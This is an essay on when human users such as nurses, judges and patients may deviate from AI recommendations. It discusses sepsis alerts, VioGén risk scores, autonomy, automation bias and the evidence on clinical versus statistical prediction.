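# When users may deviate from AI recommendations: human autonomy and the design of human oversight

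## Recommendations, users and the ways of deviating

Many AI systems advise a person who then makes the decision. For example, software estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, a defendant to reoffend or a borrower to default, and a nurse, judge or bank officer decides what to do after seeing the estimate. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people check and correct what such systems produce. Its simplest form is letting the user reject the advice. Some institutions let users do this freely, others require reasons or a second signature, and a few do not allow it.

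In an invented case, an elderly man arrives in an emergency department with low blood pressure and a fast pulse. Software in the hospital's electronic record calculates a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment, and alerts the nurse. The hospital's protocol requires intravenous fluids immediately after a sepsis alert. But the nurse has seen a dialysis catheter below the man's collarbone, and his record, opened ten minutes ago, contains nothing about dialysis. She thinks giving the fluids would be a mistake, because his kidneys cannot clear a large volume and the fluid could end up in his lungs.

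Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reported almost the same sequence of events at a hospital in Nevada. A charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to give the fluids because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. The hospital declined to discuss the case but described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment.

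In the invented case, the nurse is the user because she receives the recommendation and decides what to do with it. The patient is the person affected. One individual can be both, as when someone asks a chatbot whether a symptom needs a doctor. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use and sets the user's working conditions. It wrote the protocol, and it decides how many patients the nurse has and what happens to her if she refuses. The developer built the model and chose the data it uses. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) described one such model, which tracks more than 150 variables per patient, including vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. The model notifies the nursing staff, who can then inform a physician. The nurse may still have private information, a relevant fact that the system lacks, such as the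 catheter.

### What counts as a deviation

A recommendation is an output, such as a score, alert, ranking or proposed action, that a system offers to the person who makes the decision. In *AI that suggests solutions*, an article on algorithmic advice in the justice system, Sanz Gallardo (2026) adds that it does not bind that person or trigger any measure by itself.

In the sepsis case, the model estimated the risk and the hospital's protocol attached an action to that estimate. The nurse could agree that the man probably had sepsis and still reject the fluids. Sanz Gallardo sees the same link between estimate and action in VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Each risk level comes with a set of police measures, so the classification works as a "pre-decision" even though an officer formally has the last word. Anyone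 who asks whether users follow a system has to specify whether they mean the estimate or the action that an institution has tied to it.

A deviation is any decision that differs from the recommendation, whether the user ignores, adjusts or rejects it. The nurse deviates if she gives half the usual volume or never hangs the bag. An override is a deviation in which the user formally replaces the system's output with their own decision, as when the nurse opens the record, cancels the sepsis pathway and enters another plan. The hospital can later find and count overrides, but other deviations may leave no trace, which makes them hard to study or punish.

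Discretion is the authority to choose among permitted decisions by one's own judgment, which is different from the ability to refuse. Hart was able to refuse, but the argument was about whether he had the authority to do so.

### Degrees of permission

A deployer can permit deviation to different degrees, which would look like this for the nurse:

| Degree of permission | What it means in the sepsis case |
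|---|---|
| Free to ignore | She closes the alert and carries on |
| Free after giving a reason | She must enter a reason, such as "dialysis patient", before she can continue |
| Free with a second approval | She must get a physician or supervisor to agree |
| Free in one direction only | She may start treatment on a patient without an alert, but may not withhold it from a patient with one |
| Forbidden | She must give the fluids |

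Designers of clinical software have their own names for some of these. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of software for back and neck patients, distinguishes passive alerts, which the physician only has to acknowledge, from soft stops, which require a reason, and hard stops, which block the order. Other sources use the terms differently. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually requires only acknowledgement, and users can override some hard stops after consulting a pharmacist or a specialist. "Hard stop" can therefore mean a prohibition in one hospital and a second approval in another. How much an alert interrupts users is separate from how much it restricts them, since a pop-up can interrupt their work and still let them dismiss it without giving a reason.

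Users and deployers may also disagree about how much freedom the user has to deviate. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relays the account of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. A sepsis alert fired for one of her patients, and she was sure that the algorithm had not factored in his leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong, so she drew the blood. The medical center replied that it recommends the protocol but does not require it, and that a nurse with strong doubts should use her clinical judgment and contact the physician. On paper, Beebe had more freedom than she thought, but she acted on the rule as she understood it.

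VioGén is the clearest example of a system that lets users deviate in only one direction. The current rule is in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), a directive from Spain's Interior Ministry that took effect on 30 June 2025. Officers fill in a form of risk indicators, and the system assigns a level of low, medium, high or extreme. They may then raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not capture and consider the change necessary to protect the woman better. The provision covers only increases. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which examined the previous version, states that officers could not lower the score. The likely reason is that an unnecessary increase uses up police time, while an unjustified reduction could lead to a woman's death. According to Eticas, the developers had already set the lowest threshold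 so as to miss few dangerous cases, even if that meant more false alarms. An upward-only rule applies the same priority to the officer's judgment, but it also prevents an officer from lowering the level when there is good evidence that it is too high.

In the most restrictive systems, the user may receive no recommendation to reject. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found hospitals that had deleted certain laboratory tests from the ordering menu, and had to add the category "restriction of choice" to an existing classification to cover them.

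### Advice and systems that act

Advice takes effect only when the user acts on it, but some newer systems act without waiting for the user. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) proposes a five-level gradient to mark the difference.

The fluids example illustrates the levels. At A0, informational support, the software might display the man's blood pressure over the past hour. At A1, advisory decision support, it flags probable sepsis and suggests fluids. At A2, human-confirmed execution, it prepares the order, which a clinician must authorise for that patient before it goes out. At A3, bounded delegated action, the system may release the order itself within limits the hospital has set in advance. At A4, adaptive autonomous management, the software might keep adjusting the man's treatment as his condition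 changes.

Liu and Liu single out the boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, software begins to prepare actions that are ready to carry out, and Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation for each one. At A3, they no longer require it. They classify a particular task and action within a particular workflow rather than a whole product, so the same hospital software could be at A1 for fluids and at A3 for appointment reminders. They do not argue that hospitals should move up the levels, and say that A1 or A2 may remain the right one.

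What a user must do to deviate changes between A2 and A3. At A1 and A2, a person must act before the output takes effect, which is what people usually mean by a human in the loop. If the nurse does nothing, the patient gets no fluids. At A3 the fluids run unless she stops them, so to deviate she has to notice what is happening, know that she can stop it and do so in time. If the action takes seconds or cannot be undone, her right to intervene may be of very little use. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, recommends human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions, and treats drafting an order for approval and placing it as different levels of agency. Scientific American mentions systems that can adjust a patient's oxygen flow or reorder an emergency department's queue with little human input. Most questions about following and rejecting recommendations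 arise at A1 and A2.

### Three claims in the name of autonomy

That gradient concerns the machine's autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, call it functional autonomy, the capacity to operate without outside control, which bees and robot vacuum cleaners also have. Human autonomy is more demanding. It is a person's capacity to govern their decisions by reasons and values they accept as their own.

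Disagreeing with a machine does not prove that a person is autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren, drawing on Kant, count both blind obedience to authority and arbitrary choice without considered reasons as failures of self-rule. A nurse governs herself when she weighs an alert and then follows it, but not when she starts fluids only because an alert appeared or dismisses alerts because they irritate her.

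People who defend the freedom to deviate on grounds of autonomy may be making any of three claims, and these need different defences.

One of the three kinds of autonomy is a person's control over their own life. In the sepsis case it belongs to the patient, and it is the only kind that fits the definition exactly. Olenski (2026), in *AI is forcing healthcare to decide whose autonomy it will protect*, argues that a human in the loop does not secure it, because an algorithm may already have decided which appointment a patient gets or which message reaches a doctor long before anyone asks for consent. Olenski says patients need to know when AI is influencing an important decision, and need a way to correct the facts, question the output and reach someone with authority to reconsider it. The nurse's right to override the AI gives the patient none of this unless she talks to him. He could have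 told her about the dialysis, for example.

When nurses and judges speak of their autonomy, they usually mean discretion, the use of professional judgment in other people's cases. Because discretion is power over someone else, it has to be justified mainly by that person's interests. Sanz Gallardo defends the "decisional freedom" of judges in this way, by appealing to the guarantee of an independent and impartial tribunal in the European Convention on Human Rights. That guarantee exists for the people whose cases the court hears. Professionals also have a stake of their own. Beebe told reporters of her "moral distress" at knowing the right thing to do and being unable to do it, and a rule that makes people act against their conscience affects their autonomy in the strict sense.

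The third claim is about society's control over machines. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI combined it with the other two in its 2019 ethics guidelines. In a passage that PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces, the group wrote that respect for human autonomy requires systems to support "the user's agency", serve a democratic society and "allow for human oversight". The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI, alongside effects on the labour market. The concern is whether people collectively still direct the systems they depend on, which is also part of why the law requires human oversight of some systems.

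A single override can serve one of these and damage another. Suppose a Spanish officer raises a woman's risk level from medium to high. The officer has exercised professional judgment and may well have made her safer. But the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's protocol makes the police measures for each level compulsory, and officers assess the risk and assign measures whether or not she has filed a complaint. If she did not want the police more involved in her life, the override has reduced her control over it.

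Professional judgment can also conflict with public control. A health ministry might, for example, make the sepsis protocol binding after a public inquiry into late treatment. A nurse who overrides it keeps a human in charge of the machine for one patient, but if thousands of nurses override it on weak grounds, the public loses its say over how hospitals treat sepsis.

### Two opposite errors

People who are free to deviate from AI recommendations can misuse that freedom in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong. The nurse would show this bias if she saw the catheter, understood what it meant and gave the fluids anyway because the system had flagged sepsis. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. The nurse would show this aversion if she habitually dismissed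 alerts from a model that detects sepsis more reliably than she does.

Hospital staff describe both over-trust and distrust. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, said that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that colleagues have trouble trusting the alerts they get. Such distrust is justified unless the alerts are better than the nurses' own judgment, in which case it is algorithm aversion.

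The ideal between the two errors is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The adherence rate, the share of recommendations that users follow, does not measure this. Suppose two nurses receive the same 100 alerts, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and each follows 80, an adherence rate of 80 per cent. The first follows all the right alerts and rejects all the wrong ones, and so makes 100 correct decisions. The second follows 60 right alerts and all 20 wrong ones and rejects the other 20 right ones, and so makes 60 correct decisions. She would have made 80 by following every alert without looking.

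A hospital can tell the two nurses apart only if it knows which alerts were right, and it often finds out late or never. A blood culture may show in a day or two whether the man had an infection. But if the nurse withheld the fluids, nobody will find out how they would have affected him.

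## The case for leaving users free to deviate

A hospital has to decide whether a nurse may withhold fluids that an AI recommends, even when it cannot tell whether withholding them was right. People who think she should be free to refuse usually appeal to respect for persons, responsibility, the values that recommendations contain, and the skill that users may lose once they stop judging for themselves. They seldom base their case on whether good refusals outnumber bad ones.

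### Respect for persons

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that because adults can form their own views of what matters and act on them, other people have a duty to let them do so, which only a weightier duty can override. Someone who deceives or coerces an adult, or makes a decision for her because he thinks he knows best, breaches that duty.

Software has no duties, so it is unclear how a treatment ranking could respect anyone. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare it to a clock, which ought to show the time but has no obligation to. A clock that runs slow is defective, and the obligations fall on the people who make and sell it. Similarly, an AI system ought not to obstruct people's self-government, and its designers, sellers, users and regulators have a duty to ensure this. To work out what this requires, they ask what a human would owe in the machine's place. A human adviser should be able to say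 openly, when asked, how she is steering someone, so software should not steer people by cues that nobody could disclose. She should also not encourage people to stop thinking, so software should discourage blind deference.

By this standard, recommending is not wrong in itself. When Spotify suggests a song, the listener can play another one. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that the problem arises when influence is hidden, information is missing, or the user has no meaningful alternative. A deployer that forbids deviation turns advice into an order, which leaves the user without a meaningful alternative.

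Respecting people's autonomy does not require them to decide everything themselves. Handing a task to a machine can be an autonomous act if nobody forces it and it frees time for things the person cares about more. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, describe the aim as being able to decide when and in what form we give up our autonomy. They worry about people who must use a system to avoid exclusion and people who become dependent through overconfidence or fatigue. On this view, a user who follows every recommendation may be fully autonomous, provided she chose to and can stop.

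How much a restriction limits autonomy also depends on what it restricts. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which restricting someone's religion is a grave matter but making her stop at a red light hardly affects her autonomy. Similarly, a warehouse that fixes the order in which staff pack boxes limits their autonomy only slightly, while a clinic that fixes a cancer patient's treatment limits the patient's autonomy a great deal. But the autonomy at stake in the clinic is the patient's, so respect for persons is a much weaker reason to let a nurse deviate from an AI recommendation than to let a patient do so.

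### Answering for a decision

Professionals usually defend their freedom on other grounds, arguing that whoever answers for a decision must have been able to change it. *Doctors’ perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems* reports interviews with doctors in Singapore, most of whom expected to keep the final say over antibiotic prescriptions because they would be liable for malpractice. Many official statements rest on the same idea. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) quotes several, including the 2018 Montreal Declaration, which reserves the final decision for humans, where time and circumstances permit, on anything that affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation.

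The central moral claim seems right. If the protocol compels the nurse to give the fluids and the man's lungs fill, she can truthfully say that she had no choice, and it would be unfair to blame her. But the principle requires only that blame follow control, so a hospital can satisfy it either by letting her refuse or by accepting the blame itself. If the hospital promised in writing to answer for every infusion given under the protocol, it would treat her fairly even if she were never allowed to refuse.

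Under that arrangement, the patient might still have no one who can justify his treatment to him. Pozzi and colleagues treat this as a condition of accountability, which requires someone who can reconstruct the reasons for the chosen treatment. A nurse who may not question an alert can report that it fired, but she cannot say why the fluids were right for him. This is a better reason for giving her control than her legal exposure, because it concerns what the patient is owed.

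Leaving users free to deviate also takes more than an override button. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, set out three conditions under which a doctor can take responsibility for a decision made with AI. She needs enough information to judge whether the recommendation suits the patient, the competence to weigh it against other medical knowledge and the patient's wishes, and working conditions that leave her a real choice. Staff shortages or fear of lawsuits can remove that choice. Funer and Wiesing do not insist that she understand how the model produced each output, since medicine already relies on treatments that trials have shown to work for reasons nobody fully knows. But they note that disagreeing is harder than agreeing, because a person who rejects an algorithm's output often has to produce more and better evidence than went into it. Without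 legal protection for those who deviate, they expect recommendations to become "quasi-commands". Doctors would then carry the blame for decisions they could not change in practice.

### The values in a ranking

A recommendation can be factually correct and still be wrong for the person who receives it. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) makes this argument about Watson for Oncology, a system that IBM was then marketing to cancer doctors. Watson used the patient's record, more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks to sort treatments into green (recommended), amber (for consideration) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival. Some terminally ill patients want another round of chemotherapy and others want comfort, but Watson ranked treatments as if everyone wanted the longest life.

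Trials can measure how long patients survive on a treatment, but the best choice also depends on how a patient values that time, which only she can judge. Suppose treatment A gives a patient 24 months on average with severe side effects, and treatment B gives 18 months with mild ones. A ranking by survival puts A first for everybody. But if the patient values a month on B at 0.9 of a month in good health, B is worth 18 × 0.9 = 16.2 healthy months to her. B is then better for her if she values a month on A at less than 16.2 / 24 = 0.675. A patient who values it at 0.5 should choose B, and one who values it at 0.8 should choose A.

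McDougall saw two dangers in the ranking. It was based on values that were not the patient's, and because the screen did not show that it depended on values at all, the patient and her doctor might take it for the right answer.

An obvious reply is that Watson only advised. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, in *Ethics of medical AI*, distinguish delegating advice from delegating a decision, and observe that Watson's users delegated only advice, at least in theory. Doctor and patient could look at the list, talk about what she wanted and pick the amber option. McDougall had anticipated this reply and thought it insufficient, because the patient's values would enter only as a reaction to a list already ranked by someone else's values. Di Nucci and colleagues concede part of the point. Watson supported doctors by solving the problem they were supposed to solve, so a hospital could gradually move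 from consulting it to obeying it.

McDougall's remedy was "value-flexible" design, in which the patient's own goals drive the ranking from the start. She took encouragement from an urban planning simulation built for stakeholders with sharply opposed values. Its designers favoured none of them and let each group name what it cared about and compare the options by those values. In a cancer system designed this way, patients would answer questions about side effects before any treatments were ranked.

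If such a system worked well, patients would have less reason to deviate from it. To that extent, the argument from values is an argument for better advice, and the freedom to reject advice is a stopgap. Patients would probably still need that freedom, because people change their minds during an illness and a questionnaire may miss what matters most to them. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest measuring Watson's effect on autonomy by value-congruence, the fit between what a patient chooses and what she says she values. The idea comes from research on patient decision aids. A hospital could use this measure to find out whether patients' choices fit their stated values better or worse once a system starts ranking the options.

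Doctors also deviate from recommendations to respect their patients' values. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, a history of intestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with such drugs and fears bleeding. The evidence on small clots is mixed. Both options are cautious, but treatment guards against another clot while monitoring guards against a haemorrhage, and an accuracy score can't determine which the patient should fear more. The doctor may compromise on a short course of the drug, which she would not have considered without the recommendation.

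### Skill and domain-specific autonomy

One of the junior doctors in Singapore worried that clinical judgment under heavy reliance on AI would become "like a muscle you don’t exercise". *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) develops this worry into a general account of how decision support affects its users. It focuses on domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular field of skill. A radiologist could lose this autonomy in reading scans but keep it everywhere else. Its two parts are skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgments in the field, and authentic value-formation, which is the capacity to form values and preferences about the work that are genuinely one's own.

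Users' competence can suffer immediately, because AI systems seldom show that they are failing. A person who picks up a broken shovel can see the damage. Radiologists who run an MRI scanner know that the image will be poor if the patient breathes at the wrong moment, so they pause the scan. An AI model becomes less reliable on cases unlike those it was trained on, but its user often cannot tell which cases those are, and so does not know when to rely on the model and when to check it. Confidence scores are an imperfect guide, since small changes to an image can make a model give a wildly wrong answer with high confidence.

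Buijsman and colleagues describe this as a failure of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. They count it as a loss of autonomy as well as accuracy, because a nurse who feels sure without good reason cannot tell whether she is achieving her own goal of treating the man well.

Over the years, users who leave part of their work to a machine may also lose the knowledge that work requires, and with it their confidence. Buijsman and colleagues cite signs of lost knowledge or lost confidence among doctors, auditors and financial staff. Losing confidence is harmful even when the knowledge remains, since a user may spot an error but no longer dare to act on it.

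Their claim about values is more speculative. They argue that a person's values can change authentically only if she could in principle notice the change and judge whether it fits who she is. They rely on a 2023 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. The writers tended to adopt its slant, both in their posts and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent when it went against it. From this and similar results, Buijsman and colleagues conjecture that long use of a biased system could gradually change a professional's values without her knowledge. An effect found after one writing session may not extend to a judge's settled view of how much risk justifies detention, but a judge might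 see the same tool's scores thousands of times.

They propose remedies for the whole working arrangement, not just the algorithm. The most important is role specification, which means deciding carefully what the person and the machine each do. They advise against having both work on the same task with the person there to correct the machine, because errors are rare and hard to see, attention wanders and the person gets little practice. They prefer that the two work separately. In a Swedish study of breast screening by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), one radiologist and one AI system examined the same images independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. This saved labour and improved cancer detection, and the radiologist continued to read whole scans without help.

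Where people do have to judge a system's output, Buijsman and colleagues want them to receive defeaters, information that gives them a reason not to trust it. Some defeaters cast doubt on the system's reliability, such as a warning that this patient is unlike those in the training data. Others support a different conclusion. NarxCare predicts whether patients asking for opioids may be addicted by searching their history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A flag on veterinary prescriptions would alert the doctor to a possible innocent explanation. In the sepsis case, a note under the alert that the record held no information on kidney function would also be a defeater.

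To protect users' values, Buijsman and colleagues recommend reflective practice supported by "positive friction", such as a pause in which the interface asks the user what she is trying to achieve. Systems could also adapt to the user's values, so that hers do not drift towards the system's. Regular work without AI would maintain users' skills, as training does for pilots. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for friction and defeaters is still limited, and that nobody yet knows whether special training helps people notice a system's failures.

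They also concede that many losses of skill are harmless. Few people miss the mental arithmetic that calculators took over, and a programmer who writes better software with AI than she did alone may have gained on balance. Advice also doesn't always weaken its users. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, a review of earlier research, found four studies reporting that AI may strengthen doctors' control over their decisions, especially among the less experienced, by confirming their judgment or suggesting options they had missed. Defenders of the skill argument therefore have to explain why a particular skill is still needed, for example to catch the system's errors or to cope when it is down.

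Even then, the argument supports having people practise their judgment more directly than it supports letting them deviate. A nurse who is free to reject every alert may still accept them all and forget what she knew, while a nurse under a binding protocol might keep her skills if she had to record her own assessment before the alert appeared. Permission to deviate still matters, because people have little reason to keep forming judgments that cannot change anything. That permission also has to exist in practice. Buijsman and colleagues note that doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk their licences, and they count that pressure as a harm to autonomy in itself.

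### Deciding about other people

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that a judge or nurse has any claim to autonomy in these decisions, because discretion is power over other people. A defendant presumably cares more about getting a good decision than about the judge's autonomy.

Funer and Wiesing accept the premise and base their defence on it. They say patients may make unreasonable, even arbitrary, decisions about themselves, but doctors have no such right. They call a doctor's professional autonomy "purposeful" because she has it in order to fit treatment to each patient's circumstances and wishes, which general rules cannot fully cover. Like a trustee with wide powers over a child's inheritance, she may not use it for her own benefit.

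This reply preserves professional discretion but makes it depend on results. Funer and Wiesing see no categorical objection to a restriction that serves patients better. They hold that a doctor has no right to ignore AI support that demonstrably leads to better decisions for patients. She still has the right not to follow it, and may have a duty not to, when she has arguments that it does not recommend the best course for her particular patient. The nurse must therefore take the sepsis alert seriously, and she may refuse to give the fluids because of the catheter but not because she is tired of alerts.

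The trust also limits what counts as a good reason for taking discretion away. Di Nucci and colleagues separate delegating a task because the machine does it better from delegating it because the machine does it more cheaply, and argue that only the former could justify giving Watson more control over a patient's treatment. Early studies could not establish that Watson was better than specialists, because they measured how often its suggestions agreed with theirs. One found agreement in 96.4 per cent of lung cancer cases and 81 per cent of colon cancer cases, counting a specialist's choice as a match even if Watson had listed it as amber.

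A trustee needs guidance on when to act, and official statements give little. Pozzi and colleagues complain that guidelines tell people to overrule AI "when necessary" and leave each user to decide what that means, so a professional who simply dislikes algorithms can reject a reliable one in good conscience.

The idea of a trust fits doctors better than judges. A doctor can usually ask the patient what he wants. A judge deciding on bail has duties to the defendant, possible victims and the public, and cannot settle the matter by asking any of them, so the law has to define which reasons count. If the law makes housing relevant, a judge may depart from a risk score because the defendant has since found a stable home, but she may not depart from it because of her own theory of who deserves prison.

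Funer and Wiesing separately discuss the professional's own claim of conscience, for which abortion and euthanasia are the standard examples. A doctor may decline to take part in something she finds wrong and refer the patient elsewhere, as long as this does not endanger or discriminate against the patient and the case is not an urgent emergency. Conscience therefore entitles her to step aside, but not to replace the recommendation with her own decision. The nurse's case is an emergency, so she needs the stronger ground that the fluids could harm her patient.

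### Deciding about one's own life

These complications do not arise when the user is also the person affected. Suppose a health app advises a woman to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, because it would cut her risk of a heart attack over ten years from 10 per cent to 7. She declines because she does not want to take a daily pill for that benefit. More data might change these estimates, but it could not show that she is wrong about how much trouble a reduction of three percentage points is worth to her. If she wanted the statin and her doctor withheld it because he would not bother with it himself, he would be misusing his position.

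Respect for persons applies directly to the woman's choice, without an appeal to the purpose of a profession. She bears most of the consequences, so she doesn't have to justify the choice to anyone else, and the values at issue are hers. Nor does she have to be a better judge of heart disease than the app. Proof that the alerts beat the nurse's judgment would be a serious reason to restrict the nurse, but similar proof about the app would only give the woman a reason to listen to it.

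*Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes hard paternalism, which overrides the judgment of competent, informed people for their own good, from soft paternalism, which does so when their capacity or information is reduced. A rule that bound the woman to the app's advice would be hard paternalism, with the programmers' values in place of a doctor's. Many Western legal systems already rule this out for medical treatment. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* explains that they require free and informed consent on the basis of both autonomy and the integrity of the person.

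Milder pressure is harder to judge. Laitinen and Sahlgren would allow a benevolent nudge only if the person faces a substantial and preventable harm, the nudge is highly likely to prevent it, the benefits outweigh the risks, and nothing less restrictive would work. An app that showed the woman her risk once more before recording her refusal might meet these conditions, but it would fail them if it kept asking until she gave in, because a single clear warning interferes less and gives her the same information.

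The patient's freedom to refuse a recommendation weakens if she cannot understand the choice, or if her decision endangers others, as when someone with an infectious disease ignores advice to stay at home. It also may not include a right to care without AI. *The ethics of machine learning-based clinical decision support* points out that patients generally have no right to outdated procedures, and that having to offer every procedure both with and without AI could strain a health service. She can refuse the statin, but she may not be entitled to have a human calculate her risk by hand. The same article warns against leaving patients to decide alone, without information or advice. That risk grows as more people consult AI applications on their own, which *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* describes as the most important change in patients' autonomy. A patient who uses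 an app alone can reject its advice, but there may be no one to notice if the app has her age wrong.

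## The case for restricting deviation

Defenders of binding recommendations argue first that if nurses and judges have discretion for other people's benefit, they should lose it when those people would be better off without it. They also argue that like cases should be treated alike, and that freedom to deviate allows bias and random variation that a fixed rule would prevent.

### The claim to an accurate decision

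Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients under a binding AI protocol that is wrong for 100 of them. It then allows nurses to deviate. They correct 30 of those errors but make 80 new ones, so 150 patients get the wrong treatment. The 30 patients who benefited can say that a nurse's deviation helped them, but the 80 who were harmed will probably never learn that the protocol would have given them the right treatment. A patient who cannot know in advance which group he will fall into faces a 10 per cent risk of the wrong treatment if the protocol is binding and a 15 per cent risk if nurses may deviate, so he has good reason to want it enforced.

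The legal scholar Aziz Huq reached a similar view about government decisions. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Huq examined the possible grounds for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. He suggested a right to better decisions instead, whether humans or machines make them.

Whether users make more errors than they correct is an empirical question, and researchers have compared experts with formulas for about a century. As Recht recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners in the 1920s by assigning 0 or 1 to each of 21 factors, such as age and work history, and adding them up. The score's predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 85 and 80 per cent for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions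 of a violation were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 per cent for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas the score gave a prediction for every prisoner.

The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this study and a dozen others in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether a specialist or a formula built on past frequencies predicts better when both have the same facts and there are few possible outcomes. The formulas were seldom worse and often much better. Later reviews had similar results. Grove and colleagues (2000) compared 136 predictions. The formula was clearly more accurate in 46 per cent, the specialists were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6 per cent, and the rest were about even.

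Recht thinks this result is almost inevitable once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success. Suppose 100 patients have identical hospital records, and 70 of them have sepsis. The most accurate policy based on the records alone is to call all 100 septic, which is right 70 times. If a nurse decides that 20 of them don't have sepsis, but picks those 20 no better than chance, she can expect to be right for 56 of the other 80 and 6 of her 20, or 62 in all.

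The general proof works the same way. Among people with identical data, let q be the share who have the outcome, and let S(p, y) be the score for predicting p when the outcome is y (1 if it happens, 0 if not). The average score for that group is q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0). This formula contains nothing specific to any individual, so the best prediction depends only on q and the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, a common measure that squares the gap between prediction and outcome, the best prediction is q itself, or 0.7 for these patients.

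The proof assumes that the future resembles the past and that nobody knows anything beyond the recorded data. Neither assumption always holds in a hospital. Recht notes that medical risk scores lose their accuracy within years but may stay unchanged for decades.

Recent medical evidence is also less one-sided than Meehl's. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians' predictions of patient outcomes with those of statistical models. In 124 comparisons of how well each separated high-risk from low-risk patients, the models did better in 25 per cent and the clinicians in 28 per cent, with no significant difference in the rest. The models did better in the four studies that also compared calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the actual frequency of outcomes.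 Nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias, and the clinicians may have had information that the models lacked. Even so, a hospital that wants to require its nurses to follow a sepsis alert cannot rely on Meehl alone and needs evidence that the alert performs better than they do.

### Noise and unequal treatment

Burgess's scoring was crude, since it gave every factor the same weight. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes showed that even models with unoptimised weights like these tend to beat intuition when both predict a number from other numbers. This suggests that much of the formula's advantage comes from its consistency.

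Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, define noise as variability in judgments that should be identical, as distinct from bias, which pushes judgments in one direction. In a New York Times essay that Bownds (2021) excerpts, they describe a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 cases. The sentence depended heavily on the judge. For a crime with an average sentence of seven years, two judges picked at random would differ by three and a half years, according to Labaree (2021), in *Kahneman et al — Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*

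People in organisations where expert judgments vary widely tend not to notice the variation. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that 828 executives expected expert judgments to vary by about 10 per cent. In a test at one insurance company, underwriters' prices for identical policies differed by a median of 55 per cent.

Noise adds to error even if it cancels out on average. The mean squared error of a set of judgments equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, with noise measured as the standard deviation. Suppose the right premium for a policy is $10,000, and one underwriter quotes $8,000 and another $12,000. Their average is correct, but each is off by $2,000. A formula that always gives $11,000 is biased, but its squared error is only a quarter of theirs. The company loses money on the underpriced policy and loses the customer on the overpriced one, and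 these losses do not offset each other.

Sentencing in the United States is also close to a test of what happens when a binding recommendation becomes optional. After Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, judges had to sentence within set ranges, and the variation between them fell significantly. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory, and the disparity doubled, according to strategy+business. These figures measure how much judges agree, not whether their sentences are just, since a rule that sent every bank robber to prison for 40 years would eliminate variation too.

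Software removes noise only if it returns the same output for the same input. A fixed formula does, but a language model can answer the same question differently on different days, so a deployer would have to test it for noise as well.

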